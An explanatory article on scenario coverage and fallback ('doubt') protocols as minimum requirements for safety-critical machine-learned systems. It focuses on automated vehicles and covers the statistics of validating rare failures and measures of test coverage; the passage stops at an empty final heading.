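# Scenario Coverage and Doubt-Protocol Testing as Minimum Requirements for Safety-Critical Learned Systems

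## What scenario coverage and doubt protocols require

Scenario coverage and doubt-protocol testing are two minimum requirements for machine-learned systems whose errors can injure or kill. A learned system is one whose safety-relevant behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data. Such systems steer cars, help fly aircraft, read medical scans and select military targets. For scenario coverage, the developer must show, largely in simulation, that testing has reached the rare and dangerous situations the system may meet. For doubt protocols, the developer must show that the system behaves safely when its inputs or its own confidence no longer justify normal operation. "Doubt" here means measurable conditions, such as a low confidence score or conflicting readings from two sensors, and does not imply a mental state.

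### Why a specification is not enough

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software work from a tree of requirements. Each requirement leads to particular pieces of code and to tests of that code, so a reviewer can trace each requirement and check whether it is met. Machine learning developers largely replace the detailed specification with a set of examples, so reviewers can no longer trace requirements this way, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with a correct answer y. Some true rule y = f(x) presumably exists, but nobody can write it down. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model h until h(x) is close to y on the examples, but engineers can only find out how h treats an input unlike the examples by testing it. A single frame from an HD camera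 holds over six million values, and Paterson and colleagues accept that no data set can contain every input that an open road will produce.

Safety engineers and researchers at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany described the same difficulty in terms of faults. Engineers use the physical laws of hardware and the logical laws of ordinary software to work out where faults arise and what to test, but they have no comparable theory yet for learned models, according to the seminar's report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. The participants thought it unlikely that formal modelling of neural networks would become feasible, though they knew of successful formal verification of decision-making and path-planning components. They also argued that safety is a property of the whole system, so one learned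 component need not overturn how engineers assure the rest.

Overall accuracy, the obvious substitute when nobody can check a model line by line, is a poor measure of how the model handles rare situations. Suppose 200 of the one million camera frames in a test set show a pedestrian stepping out from behind a stopped bus at night. A detector that misses the pedestrian in all 200 loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Real test sets may well have too few such frames because, as Paterson and colleagues point out, the samples that matter most for safety are often the hardest to obtain.

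Their own worked example, a stop-sign detector, shows how easily a requirement can revert to an average. They require correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path. If a tester pools the frames of all signs, a detector could meet that figure while missing one sign in twenty entirely. The Dagstuhl participants also objected to relying on a statistical average of safety because it can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

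### From a stated domain to a single test

Testing for particular situations starts with a boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Scenarios are sequences of events that the system may meet within the ODD or at its edges.

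*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of scenario, because experts need plain language to discuss hazards and test software needs numbers. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. For example, an automated car is passing a bus at a stop on a city street at night when a pedestrian steps out from behind the bus into the car's path. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range.

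| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.8–3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Time gap | 0.5–4 s | 2 s |
| Light on the road | 1–20 lux | 5 lux |
| Rain | none, light, medium, heavy | medium |

The time gap starts when the pedestrian comes into view and ends when the car, at unchanged speed, would reach the pedestrian's path.

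Some combinations in the table are harmless. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and passes the bus with one metre to spare. If it keeps its speed, it hits the pedestrian only when walking speed multiplied by time gap is between 1 and 2.8 metres. At 0.8 m/s and half a second, the car has already gone by, and at 3 m/s and four seconds, the pedestrian has already crossed. Menzel and colleagues allowed for such relations between parameters in their definition of a logical scenario, but the industry's standard format for describing scenarios left them out. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) recounts this omission and describes a further level between functional and logical, the abstract scenario. An abstract scenario sets conditions that must hold (for example, the bus hides the pedestrian until two seconds before the car arrives) and leaves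 software to find cases that satisfy them.

Continuous ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to run. Seven car speeds, five walking speeds, eight time gaps, four light levels and four rain levels give 4,480 combinations, even without varying the pedestrian's height or clothing.

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria added. Suppose the criterion is that the car does not touch the pedestrian. At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres per second, so the pedestrian appears 22 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² on the wet road takes about 10 metres. If the brakes act half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, the car stops about 6 metres short. If the detector needs several more frames to classify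 the person as a pedestrian and the delay grows to 1.2 seconds, the car hits the person at about 15 km/h.

The values in the table are the same in both runs. Neurohr and colleagues remark that the original definition left it unclear whether a concrete scenario means the starting conditions or the whole sequence that follows. The ambiguity matters because, as in these two runs, developers can truthfully report the same test after watching quite different events.

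Engineers also have to translate the ODD from words into numerical parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats misalignment between the two versions as a major source of gaps in specifications. For example, a developer may promise operation "at night and in rain" but set parameter ranges that end at medium rain, so no test covers heavy rain even though the promise includes it.

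### Coverage, exposure and criticality

Scenario coverage is the extent to which a set of tested scenarios represents the situations in the ODD and at its boundaries. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish it from completeness, which is whether each scenario has enough detail to be usable. A catalogue can have wide coverage even if half its entries are unusable because they omit speeds. Researchers have proposed many formulas for coverage, which differ in what they count.

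Exposure is how often a scenario comes up per mile, hour or case in real use. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, grades it in words, from E4 for situations almost certain to occur in a single drive down to E1 for those with very low probability. Classes differ by roughly a factor of ten, and E0 covers situations considered incredible. Numerical estimates allow finer analysis, but de Gelder and colleagues describe a complication. Analysts can count how often pedestrians emerge from behind buses, but the chance of meeting one at exactly 1 m/s with a gap of exactly two seconds is zero, so they estimate a probability density over the ranges instead. To keep this manageable, they often assume that the parameters are independent, which seems doubtful in the bus example because people hurry in the rain.

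Criticality is how close a scenario comes to harm. A common measure is time to collision. For crossing paths, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the car's distance from the other party's line of movement divided by the car's speed. In the concrete test, that is 22.2 metres divided by 11.1 metres per second, or two seconds, the same quantity as the time gap. No single measure suits every scenario, and de Gelder and colleagues add that a scenario's criticality does not by itself establish whether the system is safe. Coverage requirements exist for scenarios with low exposure and high criticality, because ordinary driving supplies few of them and they barely affect an average.

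### Doubt protocols

A doubt protocol is the specified behaviour of a system when its inputs or its confidence no longer justify acting normally. Engineers have no standard term for this. Machine-learning researchers speak of abstention or the reject option when a model withholds an answer or passes the case to someone else. Vehicle engineers speak of a fallback and the minimal risk condition it aims for. An umbrella term is useful because each group tends to study one half of a two-step process.

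The system must detect doubt before it can respond to it. Doubt may arise because rain exceeds the limit in the ODD, because the camera and the laser scanner disagree about whether something is in the road, or because a monitor flags an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training and validation data. The Dagstuhl seminar listed the ability to detect an "out of bounds" condition as one of the necessary conditions for building a high-integrity system from low-integrity learned parts. It also noted that the monitor might itself have to be a learned model, in which case the developer must justify relying on both models.

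The system then has to respond safely. A diagnostic model can refer a scan to a radiologist, and the patient is usually no worse off for the wait. A car travelling at 40 km/h can't defer in the same way, because it keeps moving if it does nothing. The EU regulation therefore defines a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. (UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of proposed amendments, shows the change.) The system can also respond less drastically, such as by temporarily lowering its maximum speed. It can't hand over the driving, because the EU regulation forbids the remote operator to drive these vehicles.

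Paterson and colleagues observe that a car that stops for a nonexistent sign risks being hit from behind. A car that stops because of a monitor's false alarm runs the same risk. So one also has to know the answer rate, the share of cases on which a model does not abstain. Papers on abstention call this share "coverage", but it is unrelated to scenario coverage.

### Why each requirement needs the other

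Scenario coverage tests the situations that someone thought of. Behind the bus, these include pedestrians moving at various speeds in various weathers and, with effort, children, wheelchair users and people in dark coats. Nobody wrote a scenario for a man carrying a large mirror across the road, with the car's own headlamps appearing to approach in the camera image. The Dagstuhl participants agreed that "unknown unknowns" will always be unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. Of the two requirements, only the doubt protocol helps with these. If a monitor detects that the camera and laser scanner disagree, the car can slow down without correctly identifying what it has met.

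Some situations are deliberately left out of the tests. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. De Gelder and colleagues describe one approach that treats the parameter range holding 99% of the distribution as foreseeable. If an analyst applied that cutoff separately to each of five independent parameters, about 5% of encounters would fall outside at least one range (0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951). The doubt protocol has to handle those encounters too.

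A doubt protocol alone is not enough, though, because a learned model can be wrong and confident at once. If the detector classifies the road as empty with high confidence whenever a pedestrian in a dark coat is on wet asphalt, and no other sensor contradicts it, neither the alarm nor the fallback is triggered. Only scenario coverage that includes a dark coat on wet asphalt will reveal the fault. The fallback also needs its own scenarios, because a stop that is safe on an empty street may not be safe beside a bus with a cyclist close behind.

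The division between known and unknown situations is therefore less clean than it sounds. Testers can examine a doubt protocol only with situations they devised or collected. They must then argue that its success carries over to other situations, and this inference is the weakest point in combining the two requirements.

### What turns either into a minimum

Many developers already simulate scenarios and build fallbacks. To count as a minimum requirement, each practice needs a threshold, evidence, an assessor and a consequence for failing.

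The threshold is the hardest of these to write. For coverage, it would have to specify which scenarios, or what share of them, testing must reach, and the Dagstuhl report notes that no standardised set exists for judging what is missing. For doubt, it needs at least two numbers, one for dangerous cases in which the system failed to fall back and another for needless fallbacks, because a system that always fell back would pass on the first alone. Not all regulators want numerical thresholds. The drafts behind UN Regulation No. 185 relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

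The assessor usually receives the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results and analysis, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the bus, it would contain the simulation runs, reasons to trust the simulator, and the reasons for ending the time gap at half a second. The assessor may be the developer's own safety department or an outside body; under the EU regulation, it is the approval authority or its technical service. The threshold is only advisory unless missing it has a consequence, such as refusal of approval or withdrawal of a fleet from the road.

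Someone with authority may also waive a requirement in a given case. An exemption is a waiver granted under a legal procedure. The Dagstuhl participants listed among their open problems how a standard of "safe enough" could withstand political or business decisions that run counter to acceptable safety. With a waiver, there is at least an identifiable decision and a person who made it. A developer can get much the same relief by redrawing the ODD to end at dusk, which removes the requirement to test at night. That may be honest, provided the car can detect dusk and has somewhere safe to stop.

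## The statistics of proving that rare failures are rare

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long record of use without failures. A short calculation gives the length of record needed, but for failures as rare as fatal crashes, collecting that record usually takes longer than any developer can wait.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against any value of p that would have made such a record unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

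(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

Miles driven can serve as the trials. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, used as its benchmark the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ reproduces the report's best-known figure of 275 million miles, the distance an autonomous car would need to drive without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between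 2009 and 2015.

Of the claims about deaths, that one takes the fewest miles to support. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate reasonably precisely, and to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
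| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A determined company could drive the miles in the columns for injuries and crashes, so the difficulty is that deaths are so rare. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. A fleet in commercial service can supply the miles, and its crash rates are evidence in their own right, but this evidence arrives only after the decision that the test was supposed to inform.

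A tester can shorten the test by asking for less confidence. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, uses 67%. Raising confidence from 67% to 99% roughly quadruples the distance. Betschinske and colleagues also warn against extending a test after a failure until the results meet the target, since this gives an unsafe car extra chances to pass. A tester who plans from the start to tolerate one death would need about 435 million miles.

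Here, 95% confidence means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time. A car that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

### The limits set out in 1993

Aviation faced this problem long before the car industry did. Civil aircraft designers work to a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for a single system, and each aircraft has many.

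In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

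A reliability growth model is meant to use what programmers learn from the faults they remove. It fits a curve to the falling failure rate during debugging and extends it into the future. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.08% over five fixes. According to the curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

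Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down like this because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

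Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare, but only if the redundant components fail independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in ten billion encounters. But heavy rain degrades both sensors, so their misses are not independent. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written versions of a program, and added that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the failure rates in question.

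Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then existed for validating complex software to such levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, but another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is still possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

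### Confidence from understanding the design

Passenger aircraft do get certified, and their safety record suggests that they deserve to be. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), this is possible because engineers don't rely on testing alone. They derive the requirements from a hazard analysis, trace them through to the code, and check that anything else in the code does no harm. This gives them reason to believe, even before they consider test results, that the software contains few faults or none.

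Without such reasons, a clean record is weak evidence about future failures. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of m further clean hours after n clean hours is n/(n + m). This chance is one half for another n hours and 9% for another 10n.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the record with the prior confidence. Let c be the confidence, before testing, that the system has no faults at all. If it does have faults, let x be the chance that it nevertheless survives n hours. After n clean hours, the chance of surviving 10n more is

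(c + (1 − c)x¹¹) / (c + (1 − c)x).

Since x is unknown, the conservative choice is the value that gives the worst result. With c at 95%, that result is about 96%, which agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that n clean hours then make another 10n likely. With c at 50%, it falls to about 60%, and with c at zero there is no guarantee. When c is 95%, the guarantee would have been 95% without any testing, so almost all of the assurance came from examining the design. Engineers therefore need to have confidence in the design before conservative Bayesian inference can make good use of it.

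The tenfold multiplier makes gradual deployment possible. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing support 100,000 hours of operation, enough for a small fleet's first year. If that year passes without failures, the added experience supports a larger fleet the next year. They report that the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects this bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. He also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

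The argument fails at its first step for learned components, because no reviewer can trace a detector's behaviour to a design, which leaves no basis for setting c at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves and call proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative. They recommend surrounding the learned parts with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that check their output. For a car this works only in part, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear also needs learned perception. Engineers can justify prior confidence in the logic that stops the car, but much less in the detector that has to trigger it, so evidence about the detector must come mostly from tests.

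### Counting encounters instead of miles

Most miles contain nothing dangerous. If a car fails only when something particular happens, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, the miles in between add length to the test and almost no information. Betschinske and colleagues describe the split that ISO 21448 makes here: the rate of dangerous behaviour equals the frequency of the triggering event multiplied by the probability of failure when it occurs. Adding up over all types of scenario gives

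λ = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₖpₖ + u.

Here λ is the total failure rate per mile, eᵢ is the exposure to scenario type i (encounters per mile), pᵢ is the probability of failure per encounter, and u is the combined contribution of all types not on the list.

Suppose the target is one failure per billion miles, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrative target for deaths caused by self-driving cars and about a tenth of the US rate. Suppose also that the car meets a pedestrian emerging from behind a bus once every 10,000 miles. For this type alone to stay within the target, the failure probability per encounter must be below

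10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure. On the road it would take three billion miles.

The decomposition removes the uneventful driving but leaves the statistical requirement unchanged, because three billion miles would contain the same 300,000 encounters. Butler and Finelli noticed the same effect in 1993. They calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while a system receiving one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, needs sixteen months. They set the second case aside because flight control software receives ten inputs a second regardless of how it is tested.

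The saving depends on the simulator being faithful and on testers drawing speeds, gaps and weather with the frequencies found on real roads. Importance sampling relaxes the second condition by over-representing dangerous cases and correcting for it afterwards. The exposure figure is also an estimate. If analysts obtained "once per 10,000 miles" from 20 encounters in 200,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly be 50% higher. Allowing for this while keeping 95% confidence overall raises the requirement from 300,000 encounters to about 570,000.

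The example also assigns the whole target to one type. With 100 equally frequent types and an equal share for each, every type would need 30 million clean encounters, or three billion in all. Testers can instead sample all the types in proportion to how often cars meet them and apply the rule once to the pooled sample, which takes 30 million runs. But a type that a car meets only once in ten million miles would appear in about 300 of those runs, so the pooled test can establish the average while leaving the rarest types with little testing.

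### The types that are not on the list

Simulating 300 million listed encounters instead of 300,000 reduces the uncertainty in p₁ to pₖ but does not change u. Suppose that situations missing from the list occur once every ten million miles and that the car fails in one out of twenty of them. The car then fails five times per billion miles, which is five times the target, even if it handles every listed scenario perfectly.

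Some of these failures need no triggering event. The main example in Betschinske and colleagues' review is an emergency braking system that brakes unnecessarily and risks a collision from behind. A catalogue of dangerous encounters does not include an empty road with a shadow on it, so simulations based on it would miss the fault.

To reduce u, developers must find the missing types and test them, or make the system safer in situations that nobody foresaw. Finding them takes driving data, and the rule of three applies again. If a type occurs once in ten million miles on average, 30 million miles of recording have a 95% chance of including it. If there are 100 such types, about five will still be missing from the recording. Hauer and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues summarise, have developed a method for calculating the probability that a set of driving data misses a type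 of a given frequency.

That calculation needs an assumed frequency for something nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, avoids that assumption. It estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen by dividing the number of types recorded exactly once by the total number of recorded encounters.

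If we remove one encounter from the records at random, its type disappears from the list only if that encounter was its sole example. The share of encounters that are sole examples therefore estimates how often a list of about this size will be missing the next encounter's type.

Suppose a fleet records 50,000 encounters in five million miles, one per 100 miles, and 40 types appear exactly once. The estimated share of encounters that involve an unseen type is 40 ÷ 50,000, or 0.08%, which is about one every 125,000 miles. To stay within one failure per billion miles, the car could fail in no more than one in 8,000 of those encounters, and by definition nobody has tested it on any of them. In this example, the doubt protocol has to keep the failure rate that low. If it works, u can be small even though the list is incomplete.

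The estimate can't support a safety claim by itself. A count of forty sole examples could easily have been thirty or fifty by chance, and it also depends on how finely analysts divide the types. The count rises if they treat a pedestrian with an umbrella as a separate type. Merging everyone on foot into one type lowers it and makes the list look more complete, even though the roads haven't changed.

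A more serious problem is the assumption that encounters are independent draws from a stable distribution. A street parade can supply fifty encounters of one type in an afternoon. A fleet that has recorded only summers in Phoenix will eventually have few encounter types that it has recorded only once. The resulting low estimate is accurate for further summers in Phoenix, but it gives no information about snow or a kind of scooter that goes on sale next year. Betschinske and colleagues note that a poor data collection strategy may also prevent full coverage, however much data accumulates. The estimate is most useful as a warning that the list is incomplete, because a low value may only mean that the fleet has kept to familiar roads.

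### What an update does to the evidence

All these bounds apply to one fixed version of the system. Suppose the hundred test cars from Kalra and Paddock's example receive new software every month. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles, so a month without a death supports an upper bound of 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. To combine miles from different months, the developer must argue that each version is at least as safe as the one before.

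Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for the simplest kind of update, the repair of a known fault. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and they could find no limit to how much worse it might make the system. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining a neural network is a less contained change than a repair, because it can alter the model's response to inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. A system that keeps learning in service may have no fixed version to test. IDA, a US defence research institute, raises continued learning as a problem for autonomous systems generally.

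The scenario decomposition helps here because an update affects its terms differently. Exposure and the Good–Turing estimate mostly describe the road, so they remain largely valid after a software change, although other drivers will cut in more often if the new version keeps a longer gap to the car in front. The failure probabilities have to be established again, but 300,000 simulated encounters are far easier to repeat than three billion miles. Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues say that, if the replay is validated, this removes the need for a separate road test after each software change during development. If the sensors change, the full road test must be repeated.

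Repeating a test until the system passes makes the final pass weaker evidence of safety. If a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same 300,000 encounters until none remain, the final clean run does not count as 300,000 independent trials, because the developer has fitted the system to the test. Drawing new encounters for each attempt is better, but a system whose failure rate is exactly at the unacceptable limit still has a 5% chance of passing each time. After fourteen such attempts, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A minimum requirement would therefore have to make developers report how many versions failed before one passed, as well as the result of the last run.

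### Whether scenarios can replace miles yet

Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways of reducing the road testing that ISO 21448 implies. They rated each on whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what is still needed to apply it, and how much access to the system's internals it requires. They found that none could fully replace road testing. They state that the ratings are their own judgement. The negative result is more credible because Continental, which funded the work and employs two of the co-authors, is a car-parts supplier that would save money if road tests became shorter.

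Extreme value analysis, one of the more promising methods, uses near misses to estimate collision rates. It fits a curve to the closest calls in ordinary driving, measured for example by time to collision, and extends the curve to estimate how often the gap would reach zero. In studies that the review cites, this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test. But the estimates depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose, and nobody has yet established rules for choosing one.

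Researchers widely accept scenario-based testing as more efficient than driving, but Betschinske and colleagues call the overall saving uncertain and "yet to be proven", since published examples tend to be simple and narrow in scope. De Gelder and colleagues have carried out the calculation for an example system. They listed scenarios, estimated exposure per hour, simulated the responses and added up the expected failures. They concluded that more research was needed to identify the categories a complete assessment requires, which is the problem of u again.

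The review also identifies a weakness in testing within the listed scenarios. Testers who run a car at 30 and 40 km/h usually assume that nothing surprising happens at 35. Other researchers have shown that this assumption does not always hold, and a related survey cited in the review found no method that guarantees it does. Drawing values at random, as the rule of three requires, removes the need for this assumption when estimating the average failure rate, but the tests can still miss a small pocket of failures between the tested values.

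In their review, Betschinske and colleagues expect some dependence on road driving to remain even if researchers solve these problems, because checking whether a scenario list is complete requires driving data. Several measures of coverage exist for this check, but Betschinske and colleagues could not find a specific value in the literature at which coverage would count as sufficient.

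## How coverage is measured and whether it predicts failures

Nobody has settled on a sufficient value, partly because "coverage" refers to many different quantities. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed that any coverage measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by. Neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

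In their review for SUNRISE, an EU project on assessing automated vehicles, De Gelder and colleagues use these tests to sort coverage measures. They count coverage as one of six properties that scenario metrics describe, along with completeness, criticality, exposure, diversity (how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another) and complexity (how challenging a scenario is for a driver or a system).

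### Tags and their combinations

The simplest measures attach tags such as "rain" or "night" to the ODD and check which of them appear in the scenarios. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, check every tag separately within each category of scenario, such as "cut-in", and ask for n examples of each pairing:

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories).

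N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and the sum runs over all pairings of tag and category. The minimum keeps a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another. At 100% coverage, every tag has appeared at least n times in every category.

They applied the formula to HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. With 18 tags and ten categories, coverage was 100% for n = 10. Coverage calculated from their published counts falls to 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000, largely because the recordings contain few merges and lane changes by the car itself.

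Tag coverage says little about combinations of tags. Suppose an ODD has eight attributes (light, rain, road type and so on) with four values each. Four tests are enough to include all 32 values, but there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Combinatorial, or t-way, coverage is a compromise:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that appear in some test ÷ all combinations of t values.

For pairs, t is 2. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 448 pairs. Each test covers 28 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The actual minimum for eight attributes is higher than 16, but a standard construction covers every pair in 28 tests, and computer searches have reduced that to about two dozen. The table shows the most that a suite of 24 tests with 100% pairwise coverage can include.

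| Values combined | Combinations in total | Most that 24 tests can include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| 2 | 448 | 448 (100%) |
| 3 | 3,584 | 1,344 (37.5%) |
| 4 | 17,920 | 1,680 (9.4%) |
| 8 | 65,536 | 24 (0.04%) |

If a detector fails only when heavy rain, an unlit road and a crossing pedestrian coincide, this suite will probably miss the failure. Yet pairwise coverage is more demanding than some current practice. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) report in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that developers mostly justify coverage one factor at a time, or at best for interactions of two or three factors.

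Pairwise coverage passes both of Alexander's tests if analysts first remove impossible pairs from the total. The SUNRISE review gives the example of rain inside a tunnel. Coverage can't reach 100% while such pairs are counted, but deciding which to remove gives the analyst some control over the score.

### Ranges and situations

Parameter-space measures deal with continuous quantities, such as speeds and time gaps, by dividing their ranges into intervals or by estimating volumes.

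One method in the review by de Gelder and colleagues scores each continuous parameter separately. If a tester scored all five parameters of the bus example this way, eight tests would be enough for 100% coverage, because no parameter has more than eight values. The tester could choose those eight from the 4,480 possible combinations so that the car would miss the pedestrian in all of them, even without brakes.

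Glasmacher and colleagues, also covered in the review, represent each scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of parameters and measure the volume V that all the ellipsoids fill together. To estimate the total, they assume that V grows with the number of scenarios N along a Weibull curve:

V(N) = V∞ × (1 − exp(−(N/a)ᵇ)), coverage = V(N) ÷ V∞.

The parameters a and b set the shape of the curve, and V∞ is the volume it approaches as data accumulates. Coverage is a percentage of V∞, so reaching 100% would take infinite data. V∞ is also estimated from the data already collected, so it may be too low, and the coverage score too high, for a fleet that has recorded only gentle driving.

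Situation coverage, the proposal by Alexander and colleagues, divides the situations around and inside the vehicle into a finite number of cells:

situation coverage = cells that contain at least one test ÷ all cells.

Testers can reach 100% coverage because they choose how coarse the cells are. Coverage can also guide which tests to run next. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a generator that counts the tests in each cell and aims the next batch at empty cells. Once no cells are empty, it evens out the counts. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, adapt the approach to a drone in a mine.

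### Coverage of recorded driving

Analysts who extract scenarios from driving data also need to know whether the categories account for what happened on the road. De Gelder and colleagues measure this by time and by actor, meaning another road user:

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) ÷ (n × number of moments recorded),

actor coverage = relevant actors that take part in a scenario ÷ all relevant actors.

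M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t. A third measure, actor-over-time coverage, is the share of an actor's relevant moments during which the actor is part of a scenario, averaged over all relevant actors.

In the HighD data, ten scenario categories accounted for about 75% of the time. Actor coverage was 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. It fell sharply when the analysts included vehicles behind the car, because only one of the ten categories has a main actor that could stay behind the car throughout. Finding this omission is useful for anyone concerned about unnecessary braking. The scores also depend on the software that recognises scenarios, since false detections raise coverage and missed ones lower it.

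Saturation measures track whether further recording still adds anything new. One compares the distribution p of manoeuvre data estimated from the whole recording with the distribution q estimated from part of it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Another method is to count distinct sequences of manoeuvres until the count levels off, but nobody knows in advance what that number will be. Neither gives a percentage, so it is difficult to say when the data are sufficient. Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to convert a number of scenarios into an equivalent mileage, using the average distance driven in a scenario and conservative assumptions about overlap. The resulting mileage has no natural total to compare it with either.

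### Behaviours and neurons

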